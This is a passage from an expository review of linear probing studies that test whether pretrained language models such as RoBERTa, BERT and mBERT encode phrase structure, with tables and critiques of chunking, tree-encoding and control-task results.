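Arps and colleagues took their phrases from the full PTB trees. Each word gets a tag for its place in the shortest phrase that contains it: B for the beginning, I for inside, E for the end and S for a phrase of one word. (This S has nothing to do with the category S for a clause.) A detailed version of the task adds the phrase's category and, for noun phrases, keeps function tags such as SBJ for subjects. The example sentence comes out as follows:

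| Word | CoNLL-2000 | Simple BIES | Detailed BIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | B-NP | B | B-NP-SBJ |
| old | I-NP | I | I-NP-SBJ |
| dog | I-NP | E | E-NP-SBJ |
| chased | B-VP | B | B-VP |
| cats | B-NP | S | S-NP |

In CoNLL-2000, "chased" is a complete chunk, but in the BIES version it begins the verb phrase "chased cats", as it does in the tree. In BIES, one phrase can also interrupt another. In "three very slow cats", the PTB puts the adjective phrase "very slow" inside the noun phrase, so the tags are B-NP, B-ADJP, E-ADJP, E-NP.

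Since a word gets only one tag, the scheme discards most of the nesting. "Cats" is a one-word noun phrase, but it is also the last word of the verb phrase and of the clause, and S-NP records neither. This happens all the time in English, where long phrases tend to end in shorter ones. The tag shares that Arps and colleagues report for the training data make it easy to see:

| Category | Words tagged B | Words tagged E |
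|---|---|---|
| NP (without a function tag) | 12.53% | 12.27% |
| VP | 13.77% | 0.07% |
| PP | 9.73% | 0.00% |

Only about one word is tagged as ending a verb phrase for every 200 that begin one. The probe is therefore tested on both the beginnings and ends of noun phrases, but almost entirely on the beginnings of verb phrases and prepositional phrases. The test includes very few clause boundaries, because the shortest phrase containing a word is rarely a clause. As with Abney's chunks, both readings of the elephant sentence get the same tags.

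This also explains why B is so common. It makes up 43.3% of the training data, or half of all words excluding punctuation, so a probe that always predicted B would be right on half of those words.

### Results for simple and detailed tags

With four tags and one word's vectors from all of RoBERTa's layers, the linear probe has 39,940 adjustable numbers. The detailed tagset has more than 120 tags, which brings the total to over 1.2 million. Nothing in the probe makes neighbouring tags fit together, so it could in principle end a phrase that it never began. The accuracies, in percent, were:

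| Model | Simple tags | Detailed tags |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 96.0 | 91.2 |
| DistilBERT | 95.3 | 90.3 |
| BERT | 95.2 | 90.6 |
| XLNet | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Random weights | 73.8 | 58.9 |
| Always the commonest tag | 50 | 16 |

The random-weights scores are derived from the gaps that Arps and colleagues report for RoBERTa, which are 22.2 points for simple tags and 32.3 for detailed ones. The last row is derived from each tag's share of the training data.

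A random network does well on simple tags because the word alone often determines the tag, as with "the" and prepositions. The word is less informative for detailed tags. "The" can begin a subject, an object or an expression of time such as "the next day", and choosing among them requires information about the rest of the sentence. From simple to detailed tags, the random network's score falls by 14.9 points and RoBERTa's by only 4.8, so the gap between them widens.

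Arps and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign that the models learn fine-grained syntactic knowledge in training. A 32-point gap does support that, but the gap is wider partly because the random network makes more errors on the detailed tags, which leaves more room for improvement. RoBERTa makes about 85% fewer errors than the random network on simple tags and 79% fewer on detailed tags. By that measure, training helps slightly less with the detailed tags.

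The size of the gap also depends on how much labelled data the probe gets. In the April 2022 preprint, Arps and colleagues trained the chunking probes on 10,000 sentences and tested them on 2,500. For the published version they used the standard PTB split, with about 38,000 training sentences. The scores changed as follows:

| | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, simple tags | 95.9 | 96.0 |
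| Random weights, simple tags | 68.6 | 73.8 |
| RoBERTa, detailed tags | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| Random weights, detailed tags | 52.0 | 58.9 |

RoBERTa's scores barely changed, while the random network's rose by five to seven points. The test sentences also changed, so the comparison is imperfect. The likely explanation is that 10,000 sentences were already enough to train a probe to read the tags from RoBERTa's vectors, whereas a probe on random vectors has to learn from the treebank which words tend to begin and end phrases, and so keeps improving with more sentences. Common chunks that recur in the test data would also help it. The 22-point gap therefore applies only to a probe trained on this many sentences.

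### Which boundaries the probe misses

Arps and colleagues published a table of RoBERTa's correct and incorrect simple tags for about 223,000 words. The four tags amount to the answers to two yes-or-no questions: does the word's shortest phrase begin here, and does it end here? B means yes and no, E means no and yes, S means yes to both, and I means no to both. Each of the 9,141 errors can be sorted by which question the probe got wrong:

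| Tags confused | Errors | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B and I | 2,921 | the beginning |
| I and E | 2,340 | the end |
| B and S | 2,025 | the end |
| E and S | 1,232 | the beginning |
| I and S | 439 | both |
| B and E | 184 | both |

In 93% of the errors, the probe gets one of the two questions right. It almost never mistakes the beginning of a phrase for the end of one.

The probe misses a larger share of phrase ends than of phrase beginnings. Its error rate over all words is about 2% for each question, but far fewer words end a phrase than begin one. If the rows of the table are the correct tags, as in the table for LCA prediction, the probe misses 1.6% of beginnings and 2.9% of ends. If the columns are the correct tags, it misses 1.9% of beginnings and 3.7% of ends.

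One plausible reason is that English marks the beginnings of phrases more clearly than the ends. Determiners, prepositions and auxiliary verbs come first in their phrases, while the last word of a noun phrase is usually a noun that could be followed by another noun. In "luxury auto maker", from the PTB, "auto" would end the phrase if "maker" were not there. The probe needs information about the next word to tag "auto" correctly.

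For the detailed tags, Arps and colleagues report that the probe recognises the beginnings of all frequent constituents with high accuracy. They also report that it distinguishes subject noun phrases from other noun phrases, and both from noun phrases of time and place. The overall score confirms that the probe identifies at least some subjects. Words whose shortest phrase is a subject make up about 12% of the data without punctuation, so a probe that tagged every subject as a plain NP would get at least 12% of words wrong, whereas RoBERTa's probe gets 8.8% wrong overall.

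Some subjects are easy to identify. "He" and "they" are subjects by their form, and a noun phrase at the start of a sentence is probably a subject. But "the old dog" has the same form as a subject and as an object, so the probe can tell the two apart only if the vectors contain information about the phrase's role in the sentence. Because the detailed tags include such roles, the score measures more than phrase structure.

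Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare categories. Plain noun phrases, subjects, verb phrases and prepositional phrases account for 86% of the words. Adjective phrases, which were the worst of the seven categories in RoBERTa's LCA results, account for about 2%. A probe could mislabel every word in an adjective phrase and still reach 91% accuracy if it did well on the other categories.

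### Sentence boundaries without a classifier

Researchers can also look for boundaries without training a probe, by measuring how a model's vectors change from one word to the next. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) does this for Qwen3-4B, a left-to-right model with four billion parameters. The paper studies boundaries between sentences, not phrases, so its results don't show whether the model's vectors mark the end of a phrase such as "The old dog".

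They ran the model over written stories and recorded a vector h_t for each word t. Two of their measures are simple to state:

update = 1 − cos(h_t, h_{t−1})

curvature = 1 − cos(h_t − h_{t−1}, h_{t+1} − h_t)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The update is large when a word's vector points in a very different direction from the previous word's. Curvature compares the directions of two successive steps. If three successive words have the vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), both steps are (1, 1) and the curvature is 0. If the third vector is (1, 2) instead, the second step is (−1, 1), which is at right angles to the first, and the curvature is 1.

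Curvature was lowest at the last word of a sentence, and the update was largest at the first word of the next. A third measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates the number of independent directions in which the vectors near a given vector vary. It was highest at the last word of the sentence.

He and colleagues checked whether these changes only reflect other things that tend to happen near the end of a sentence. They predicted each measure from the number of grammatical links still open at a word, the difficulty of completing links there, how poorly the word's meaning fits the preceding words, and its position in the story. Adding whether the word ends a sentence improved the predictions considerably for curvature and dimensionality, but made little difference for the update or for surprisal, which measures how unlikely the model found the word. The boundary is clearer in the geometry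 of the vectors than in how well the model predicts the next word.

Punctuation is a serious alternative to sentence completion as an explanation for some of the change. The stories kept their punctuation, and He and colleagues averaged the vector of each punctuation mark into that of the word it belongs to. The vector for the last word of a sentence therefore normally includes a full stop or similar mark, which few other words have.

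Phrases rarely offer such a cue. Abney noted that text does not mark the ends of chunks as it does the ends of sentences, and this was one of the main difficulties for his chunker. He et al. studied smaller units in people, using data from 50 listeners who marked chunks in recorded speech. The listeners had a transcript without sentence punctuation. They were more likely to mark a boundary after words that left fewer grammatical links open. The measurements on Qwen3-4B cover only the written stories and their sentence boundaries.

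## Rebuilding the whole tree from word-level predictions

Testing whether a model's vectors encode complete trees requires labels that a probe can predict one word at a time but that together determine the whole tree. Chunking tags are not enough because they leave out most of the nesting, and LCA categories don't show how deep each phrase lies. In *Constituent Parsing as Sequence Labeling*, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2018) devised labels that meet both requirements. They wanted a fast parser, but the labels also suit probing because a single linear layer can predict them.

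### One label per word

Each word's label has three parts, (n, c, u):

- n comes from the number of constituents that contain both the word and the next word. For the first word, n is that number. For later words, it is the change from the previous word's number.
- c is the category of the lowest common ancestor of the word and the next word.
- u is the category of the single-word phrase above the word, if there is one.

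For "The old dog chased cats", this gives:

| Word | Constituents shared with next word | n | c | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 (S, NP) | 2 | NP | none |
| old | 2 (S, NP) | 0 | NP | none |
| dog | 1 (S) | −1 | S | none |
| chased | 2 (S, VP) | +1 | VP | none |
| cats | no next word | – | – | NP |

Labelling words with changes in the number of constituents that neighbours share, rather than the total, keeps the set of labels small. Two neighbouring words deep in a long sentence might share a dozen constituents, but that number usually changes little from one word to the next.

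Leaving aside single-word phrases and the last word, n is also the number of brackets that open just before a word, or minus the number that close just after it. No word can have both, because it would then be a single-word phrase. In the tree [S [NP The old dog] [VP chased [NP cats]]], two brackets open before "The", one closes after "dog" and one opens before "chased". Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares use this to prove that no two trees have the same labels. Trees of different shapes have brackets in different places, so their values of n differ. If two trees have the same shape but differ in a category, some c differs, because every phrase with at least two parts is the lowest common ancestor of the last word of its first part and the first word of its second.

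The proof doesn't cover phrases with only one part. The NP above "cats" is not the lowest common ancestor of any two words, so the code records it in u. If a phrase's only part is a longer phrase, such as a clause consisting only of a verb phrase, the code merges the two into one phrase with a double category.

Unlike chunking tags, these labels distinguish the two readings of "I shot an elephant in my pajamas". If the elephant is wearing the pajamas, the PTB puts the noun phrase "an elephant" inside a larger one. Two phrases then open before "an", so its n is +2, and the c of "elephant" is NP. If the shooter is wearing the pajamas, only one phrase opens before "an", so its n is +1, and the c of "elephant" is VP. All the other labels are the same. To predict the label of "an" correctly from that word's vector, a probe needs information about the phrase "in my pajamas", which starts two words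 later.

### Turning labels back into a tree

Decoding goes from left to right:

1. "The" has n = 2 and c = NP. Open two phrases, one inside the other, and call the inner one NP. The outer one has no category yet.
2. "old" has n = 0, so "dog" goes into the same NP.
3. "dog" has n = −1, so it shares only the outer phrase with "chased". Close the NP after "dog". Since c = S, the outer phrase is an S.
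4. "chased" has n = +1 and c = VP. Open a VP inside the S and put "chased" and "cats" in it.
5. "cats" has u = NP. Put an NP above it, then close everything that is still open.

The correct labels always produce the correct tree, but a probe labels each word separately, so its predictions can contradict each other. Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares describe two kinds of conflict and a simple repair for each.

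In one kind of inconsistency, two labels give the same phrase different categories. For example, the labels for "The" and "old" both specify the category of "The old dog". If the probe predicts NP for "The" and VP for "old", the decoder keeps the first category, NP, which is correct. If the probe had instead predicted VP for "The" and NP for "old", the decoder would have wrongly made the phrase a VP.

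The other kind produces a phrase with no category. Suppose the probe predicts +2 for "chased" instead of +1. The decoder opens two phrases before "chased", and the inner one gets a category. The outer one has no category and only one part, so the decoder deletes it, and the tree is still correct.

One wrong n can also misplace later words, because each n is relative to the one before. If the probe predicts +1 for "old" instead of 0, every later word is placed one level too deep. After both repairs, the tree is [NP The [NP old dog] [VP chased [NP cats]]]. Two of its four constituents are correct, and its labelled F1 is 50.

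Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares also used a special value, ROOT, when a word and the next word share only the top constituent. They introduced it to reduce the number of labels and avoid large negative values of n, which are hard to predict. ROOT also resets the count, which stops errors from spreading. With ROOT as the label for "dog", the same mistake on "old" adds one false phrase, "old dog", and the F1 is 89.

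Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares trained a BiLSTM to predict the labels and reached a labelled F1 of 90.7 on the PTB test set. The encoding therefore allows much higher scores than linear probes on frozen vectors have reached.

### A single layer on frozen vectors

Vilares and colleagues replaced the BiLSTM with a single layer that predicts the whole label from one word's vector, treating each combination of n, c and u as a separate class. They compared several kinds of vectors, including FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, as GloVe does. The labelled F1 scores on the PTB, with their BiLSTM results for comparison, were:

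| Vectors | Single layer, frozen | Single layer, fine-tuned | BiLSTM, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.9 | 42.8 | 80.7 |
| GloVe | 37.9 | 42.9 | 89.2 |
| FastText | 41.4 | 43.0 | 89.0 |
| ELMo | 69.7 | 75.8 | 92.5 |
| BERT | 78.2 | 93.5 | 92.2 |

Fine-tuning can adjust the vectors as well as the classifier. When a word has the same vector in every context, the fine-tuned scores are all close to 43, even if the vectors start out random. This is probably about the limit for a single layer that receives only the identity of one word. BERT scores 35 points higher even with its vectors frozen, and since the classifier still receives only one word's vector, the difference must come from what that vector encodes about the context.

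Fine-tuning raises BERT's score by another 15 points, because training on the treebank then also adjusts BERT's vectors to suit the labels. ELMo gains less, but its fine-tuned score isn't comparable with BERT's, because Vilares and colleagues kept ELMo's language-modelling layers frozen and let training change only how ELMo combines them.

The stronger BiLSTM classifier hides most of the difference between the vectors. With it, BERT's lead over GloVe shrinks from 40 points to three, and ELMo scores slightly higher than BERT.

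The single layer's scores also vary with the kind of phrase. Fixed vectors do best on categories with short, frequent phrases, such as NP. They fall much further behind ELMo and BERT on categories with longer phrases, such as VP, whose ends are hard to predict from a word alone.

### Three classifiers on pairs of neighbours

Arps and colleagues used the same code, including the ROOT value, but trained a separate linear classifier for each part of the label. The input is the concatenated vectors of the word and the next word. Predicting c is therefore LCA prediction restricted to neighbouring words. To keep the input from becoming too large, they used every third layer of the 12-layer models and every second layer of DistilBERT. The labelled F1 scores were:

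| Model | Labelled F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 82.6 |
| XLNet | 80.5 |
| BERT | 80.4 |
| DistilBERT | 79.9 |
| Random weights | 51.4 |

BERT's score is 2.2 points higher than in the work of Vilares and colleagues, who used only its last layer and the first word of each pair. Such a small gain from so much more input suggests that BERT's vector for a word already encodes most of what a linear classifier can extract about the boundary with the next word. The comparison is rough, because Arps and colleagues used a different version of BERT, removed punctuation and tested on the PTB's development data instead of its test set.

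The random-weights baseline is higher than the 43 that a single layer reached from the identity of one word, probably because the baseline's probe gets both words of each pair. Many pairs, such as "in the", are informative by themselves.

Replacing random weights with RoBERTa closes 64% of the gap to a perfect score. For simple chunking tags, the corresponding reduction in errors was about 85%. Training helps less with whole trees than with short phrases because trees contain many long phrases, and the probe has to find both ends of each one.

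An F1 of 82.6 still leaves mistakes in most long sentences, with about two or three wrong or missing phrases in a sentence of 15 constituents. Arps and colleagues give the example of the relative clause "who this week completed the acquisition", which the PTB annotates as an SBAR containing "who" and an S. The tree from RoBERTa merges the SBAR and the S into one phrase, which loses a level of nesting but keeps the clause's words together.

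A few constituents would be missing even if every prediction were correct. Another of the example trees has an NP whose only part is a quantifier phrase, and the version of the code that Arps and colleagues used has no label for this.

### How far the probes are from a real parser

Parsers that learn from treebanks do much better. In *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing*, Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid (2026) fine-tuned BART, a model pre-trained to restore corrupted text, to copy a sentence and mark its phrase structure. The large version reached a labelled F1 of 96.2 on the PTB test set. The best parser in their comparison, a specialised one built on a large XLNet, reached 96.4. RoBERTa's probe is about 14 points behind.

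This gap does not measure how much phrase structure RoBERTa lacks. The parsers adjust hundreds of millions of weights to fit the PTB, including arbitrary conventions such as its flat noun phrases. The linear probe can use only weighted sums to translate whatever grouping the model has into the PTB's scheme. It also labels each pair of words independently of its other predictions, whereas BART writes out the tree step by step, and each step can depend on earlier ones.

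The BiLSTM reached 92.2 on frozen BERT vectors, so a stronger classifier can recover from them at least 14 of the points that the single layer lost. But the BiLSTM also reached 89.2 on GloVe vectors, so much of that recovery comes from syntax it learned from the treebank. These results therefore don't show how much of the gap is due to information missing from the BERT vectors.

The gap does show that a complete parse cannot simply be read out of the frozen vectors. The gain from fine-tuning BERT indicates that a large part of the PTB's structure becomes linearly readable only after training on trees.

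### Whether different models yield different trees

The four models in the study by Arps and colleagues have similar scores, but their trees differ. Arps and colleagues computed each model's F1 score on every sentence and correlated these scores between models. The correlation between RoBERTa and XLNet was only 0.52. To check whether chance variation in probe training explained this, they rebuilt the trees from RoBERTa a second time, and the two sets of RoBERTa trees matched each other with an F1 of 96.3. They concluded that models with different training data and objectives make different syntactic generalisations.

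The two numbers are not comparable, since 0.52 is a correlation between scores and 96.3 measures the overlap between trees. Two models could score 80 on the same sentence with completely different mistakes. The appendix has the overlap for each pair of models as well:

| Trees compared | F1 between the trees | Correlation of sentence scores |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, two runs | 96.3 | not reported |
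| BERT and DistilBERT | 83.2 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa and BERT | 82.8 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa and DistilBERT | 82.3 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa and XLNet | 81.8 | 0.52 |
| BERT and XLNet | 80.4 | 0.52 |
| DistilBERT and XLNet | 80.2 | 0.51 |

Measured the same way, agreement between the RoBERTa and XLNet trees is 81.8, which is 14.5 points below the agreement between the two RoBERTa runs. Randomness in training the probe doesn't explain this gap. The RoBERTa and XLNet trees match each other about as well as they match the treebank.

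But judging by the same table, differences in training probably don't explain most of it. DistilBERT is a compressed copy of BERT that learned to imitate BERT's predictions. If training data and objectives were mainly responsible, these two models should agree far more than RoBERTa and XLNet do, but they agree only 1.4 points more. Nearly all of the drop from 96.3 already appears when BERT is compared with DistilBERT.

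This may be partly because the probe makes many of its decisions by a narrow margin. In the two RoBERTa runs, the vectors are identical and only the probe's training differs. Two separate models always have different vectors, even when they encode much the same information, and a small difference is enough to change a narrow decision. The tree code then amplifies the effect, because one changed n can alter several constituents. Models may also encode the same phrase in different layers, or in a form that a linear probe can read more easily in one model than in the other.

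A better comparison would be between two copies of RoBERTa trained from scratch on the same text with different random starting weights. The lower agreement with XLNet would be good evidence for Arps and colleagues' conclusion if the two copies' trees agreed at 95, but not if they agreed at 83. It would also help to know whether the disagreements follow a pattern, such as one model regularly attaching prepositional phrases to verbs where another attaches them to nouns. XLNet agrees least with the other three models, by up to three points, so its unusual training may have some effect.

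Arps and colleagues also suggest that combining two models' vectors could help a parser. This could work whatever causes the models to disagree, as long as they tend to get different phrases wrong.

### Ten treebanks in different languages

All of these results are for English. Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2023), in *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars*, applied the code to constituency treebanks in ten languages. They put one layer on top of each of four multilingual models and trained it with the model's weights randomised, frozen or fine-tuned. The models were mBERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, XLM-RoBERTa, trained on 100 languages with more text, and two versions of CANINE, which reads characters instead of subword tokens. The average F1 scores were:

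| Model | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 28.2 | 60.1 | 85.8 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 27.8 | 49.6 | 86.8 |
| CANINE-s | 27.2 | 33.7 | 69.0 |
| CANINE-c | 27.0 | 25.4 | 58.2 |

mBERT's frozen vectors beat the random ones in every language, so the English results are not a peculiarity of English. The size of the gain varies a lot. In the table below, the last column is the share of the distance from the random score to 100 that the frozen model covers, calculated from the scores in the paper:

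| Treebank | Sentences | Random mBERT | Frozen mBERT | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 5,000 | 29.8 | 56.0 | 37% |
| Hebrew | 5,000 | 41.5 | 74.5 | 56% |
| Polish | 6,578 | 42.8 | 77.0 | 60% |
| Basque | 7,577 | 32.5 | 56.6 | 36% |
| Hungarian | 8,146 | 40.0 | 69.9 | 50% |
| French | 14,759 | 14.5 | 50.1 | 42% |
| Korean | 23,010 | 33.2 | 57.4 | 36% |
| English | 39,832 | 12.9 | 57.3 | 51% |
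| German | 40,472 | 18.9 | 45.4 | 33% |
| Chinese | 50,734 | 16.1 | 56.6 | 48% |

Larger treebanks don't bring larger gains. Polish has one of the smallest treebanks and the largest gain, and German is close to the opposite. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues take this as a sign that the amount of training data for the probe doesn't drive the results. However, this comparison is between languages, whose treebanks also differ in annotation scheme and sentence length. Training the probe on different amounts of data from a single treebank would be a cleaner test.

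The English scores depend heavily on the setup. Frozen mBERT reaches 57.3 on the PTB, 21 points below the English-only BERT in the experiment by Vilares and colleagues. After fine-tuning, the difference is less than two points. The random baseline scores 12.9, compared with 51.4 for Arps and colleagues, who kept BERT's learned input vectors and gave the probe two words at a time. The term "random-weights baseline" can therefore refer to quite different setups, so only the gap between a model and its baseline within one study is informative.

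mBERT beats XLM-RoBERTa in all ten languages when the models are frozen, but on average XLM-RoBERTa is slightly better after fine-tuning. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues infer that longer training on more text doesn't by itself make a model encode syntax better. Another possibility is that XLM-RoBERTa encodes the structure in its middle layers, out of reach of a probe that sits on top of the last one. In the English experiments of Arps and colleagues, where the probe had access to several layers, RoBERTa came out two points ahead of BERT. These are different models from the multilingual ones, but the reversal is a reason not to rank models by what a probe finds in a single layer.

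Frozen CANINE-c does worse than the random network in all ten languages except Korean, German and Chinese. CANINE-s, whose training included predicting subword tokens, does better than its random version in every language except Hebrew. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues conclude that a model needs subword tokens to represent syntax. However, the probe puts CANINE at a disadvantage because it uses only the prediction for the first character of each word, so the vector for the "c" of "chased" has to represent the whole word. Fine-tuning could in principle correct for this, but both versions are still well behind mBERT after fine-tuning.

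The study also tested a suggestion by Vilares and colleagues that language models encode phrases more readily than dependencies. A model that fills in a missing word between "the" and "dog" is in effect completing a noun phrase, while the link from a word to its head seems less directly useful. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues also probed the models using dependency treebanks in 13 languages, and found no clear evidence that either kind of structure is encoded more readily than the other.

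### Distances between neighbouring words

Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT’s Syntactic Competence*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about BERT with a different encoding of trees. For each word and the one before it, the Roark-Hollingshead distance measures how high up in the tree their lowest common ancestor is:

d = (h − 2) / (H − 1)

Here h is the height of the lowest common ancestor and H is the height of the top of the tree. Words have height 1, their part-of-speech tags (such as "noun") have height 2, and each phrase is one higher than its highest part.

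The distances determine the shape of a tree if every phrase has exactly two parts. The example sentence meets this condition if "old" is grouped with "dog" and the single-word NP is left out. The phrases "old dog" and "chased cats" then have height 3, "The old dog" has height 4 and the sentence has height 5. The distances are 0.5 between "The" and "old", 0.25 between "old" and "dog", 0.75 between "dog" and "chased", and 0.25 between "chased" and "cats". Rebuilding the tree starts with the smallest distance, 0.25, which gives "old dog" and "chased cats". Next, "The" is joined to "old dog" at 0.5, and the two halves of the sentence are joined at 0.75. Niu and colleagues prove that this always works by showing that joining all the lowest pairs leaves a smaller tree of the same kind.

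They didn't train a linear probe to predict the distances. They used them as an input, to compare what they contribute with what BERT contributes. A recurrent network with five layers received BERT vectors, distances, part-of-speech tags or a combination of these, and had to write out the tree as a string of brackets and labels. The percentages of test sentences for which it succeeded were:

| Input | Well-formed tree | Exact shape | Exact shape and labels |
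|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Distances | 14.7 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Tags | 16.2 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Distances and tags | 16.5 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| BERT, distances and tags | 18.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Niu and colleagues conclude that BERT has important syntactic information, but not enough to reproduce all of syntax. BERT's low scores are weak evidence that the information is insufficient. Niu and colleagues prove that the distances contain the complete shape of the tree, but the network got the shape right for fewer than 8% of sentences when it had only the distances. Since the network fails this often even with the answer in its input, its low scores with BERT can't show that the answer is missing from BERT. Exact match is also a much harsher measure than F1, since one wrong bracket in a long sentence counts as a complete failure.

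The evidence that BERT contributes something is also mixed. Adding BERT to the distances and tags produced more well-formed trees but fewer exact ones. In a second experiment, Niu and colleagues took the network trained on all three inputs and replaced one input with random noise. The share of well-formed trees fell from 18.1% to 14.8% when they replaced the distances and to 8.0% when they replaced the BERT vectors. The network evidently relied more on BERT than on the distances, perhaps because BERT supplies hundreds of numbers per word and the distances only one.

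Their criticism of an earlier method is more convincing. Perturbed masking, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, doesn't train a classifier on a treebank. It hides one word from BERT, then hides a second, and measures how much BERT's vectors change. It then splits the sentence repeatedly so that the words within each part affect each other strongly. The resulting trees scored 42.1 on the PTB test set. Trees that ignore the words and always branch to the right scored 39.8, and the trees from BERT resembled these more than they resembled the treebank's. This method therefore recovers little of the PTB's structure from BERT. Linear probes score much higher, but those scores depend on a treebank to specify which structure to look for.

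### What is linear about the result

Arps and colleagues conclude that a full constituency tree can be linearly separated from the models' representations. However, their linear classifiers predict only labels for neighbouring words. A fixed procedure then builds the tree from these labels by adding up the values of n, opening and closing phrases, dropping contradictory categories and deleting empty levels.

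The procedure has no trained weights and contains no information about English. It also produced the trees for the random network, so it can't account for the 31-point gap between that network and RoBERTa. But it guarantees that the output is a tree. The network of Niu and colleagues had to learn to balance its brackets and failed on more than four sentences in five, whereas the procedure ensures that the linear probe's brackets always balance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the vectors themselves represent a consistent tree.

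The probe also has less to predict than it may seem. To place "chased" correctly, it only has to predict that one phrase opens before the word, because the decoder keeps track of the word's depth in the tree. When the sentence returns to its top level, the probe can predict ROOT without counting how many phrases close. No single prediction identifies a long phrase, because the evidence for its beginning and end is in separate labels, perhaps 20 words apart.

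A linear probe can read enough of the changes in nesting between adjacent words from RoBERTa's vectors to rebuild roughly four-fifths of the PTB's constituents. These include many that are too long for chunking to test.

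## How much of the score comes from the classifier and the test data

When a probe correctly tags "the" as the beginning of a phrase, it may be using information about phrase boundaries in the vector, or it may have identified the word and reproduced the tag that "the" usually had in training. The probe for detailed chunking has over a million parameters, enough to learn many such associations between words and tags. The random-weights baseline doesn't measure how many of them a probe can learn.

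### Labels that a probe can only memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure directly how much of a probe's score comes from the classifier. A control task uses the same sentences and vectors as the linguistic task, but with arbitrary labels. The experimenter randomly assigns each distinct word a label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "dog" is assigned the tag I, it has that tag in both "The old dog chased cats" and "Cats dog my steps", where the real tags are E and B. Because these labels don't depend on grammar, the probe has to identify each word and recall its label, and it can only guess the labels of words that weren't in the training data.

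Selectivity is the accuracy on the linguistic task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for part-of-speech tagging from the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds a tenth of a point to the score on the real task and more than 20 points on the arbitrary one. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped, unlike the most popular remedy, dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs during training.

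The extra capacity also changed which errors the probe made. The larger probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two cues, the plural ending and the proper name, into a distinction that was not present in ELMo's vectors. The linear probe made this error much less often.

### Control tasks for chunks and word pairs

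Arps and colleagues built two control tasks of their own. For chunking, they gave each distinct word an arbitrary tag. For LCA prediction, they gave each pair of distinct words an arbitrary category, so that "the" and "sold" would have the same label in every sentence. In both cases the arbitrary labels had roughly the same proportions as the real ones. Subtracting the selectivity they report for RoBERTa from its accuracy gives the control accuracy:

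| Task | Accuracy | Selectivity | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCA prediction | 82.8 | 58.3 | 24.5 |
| Simple chunking | 96.0 | 13.7 | 82.3 |
| Detailed chunking | 91.2 | 9.4 | 81.8 |

The probe can easily memorise labels for single words. Its input includes RoBERTa's input layer, where a vector depends only on the word and its position. A linear classifier with d inputs can generally assign any labels to d + 1 fixed points. With RoBERTa's 9,984 inputs, the probe could therefore memorise labels for almost 10,000 words if each had one fixed vector, which is more than the few thousand frequent words that make up most of any text.

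Pairs are much harder. There are far more distinct pairs than distinct words, so many test pairs never occur in training. A linear probe also can't represent most arbitrary labellings of pairs, because it only adds up a contribution from each word. Take these four labels:

| | dog | cats |
|---|---|---|
| **the** | NP | VP |
| **old** | VP | NP |

The classifier can get the top row right only if "dog" favours NP over VP more strongly than "cats" does. The bottom row requires the opposite. If each word has one fixed vector, no set of weights can satisfy both requirements.

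The control accuracy of 24.5% is close to what the probe could get by always giving the same answer, which would be about 21% if the arbitrary labels followed the rebalanced proportions described in the preprint. The selectivity of 58.3 is so large mainly because the control task is nearly impossible. This result rules out memorisation of a category for each pair, but the probe could still have memorised one for each left-hand word, which would be about as easy as memorising chunking tags. Since the left-hand word alone gives 66.5% accuracy, a control task with one arbitrary label per left-hand word would be a better test.

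Concatenated vectors do no better than averaged ones on the control task, where averaging reaches 27.0%. This suggests that concatenation doesn't simply help the probe to memorise, but the same problem weakens the evidence, because a linear probe could hardly do well on this task with either input.

### What low selectivity leaves in doubt

For chunking, a control accuracy of 82% means the probe has enough capacity to learn the usual tag of most words. So when it predicts 96% of the real tags correctly, it may be using only the word's identity for many of them.

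Memorising can't account for the whole score, because the real tag of a word like "dog" changes with its context. A probe on the random network can also identify words, yet it reaches only 73.8% on simple tags. The 13.7 points of selectivity are the gap between the score on the real task and the score on an easier kind of memorising, in which each word has only one tag, so they don't measure how much of the score comes from phrase structure.

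This also explains why the two baselines give opposite results for detailed tags. Moving from simple to detailed tags raises RoBERTa's lead over the random network from 22.2 to 32.3 points but lowers its selectivity from 13.7 to 9.4. The control accuracy is nearly the same for both tagsets, so selectivity falls because the real task gets harder. Arps and colleagues acknowledge that 9.4 is relatively low, but consider it high enough to conclude that the representations encode the tags. The lead over the random network supports that conclusion better.

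That lead is slightly overstated, because the random network is a BERT even where the trained model is RoBERTa. Comparing trained BERT with random BERT gives these gaps:

| Task | RoBERTa minus random BERT | BERT minus random BERT |
|---|---|---|
| LCA prediction | 23.4 | 22.0 |
| Simple chunking | 22.2 | 21.4 |
| Detailed chunking | 32.3 | 31.7 |

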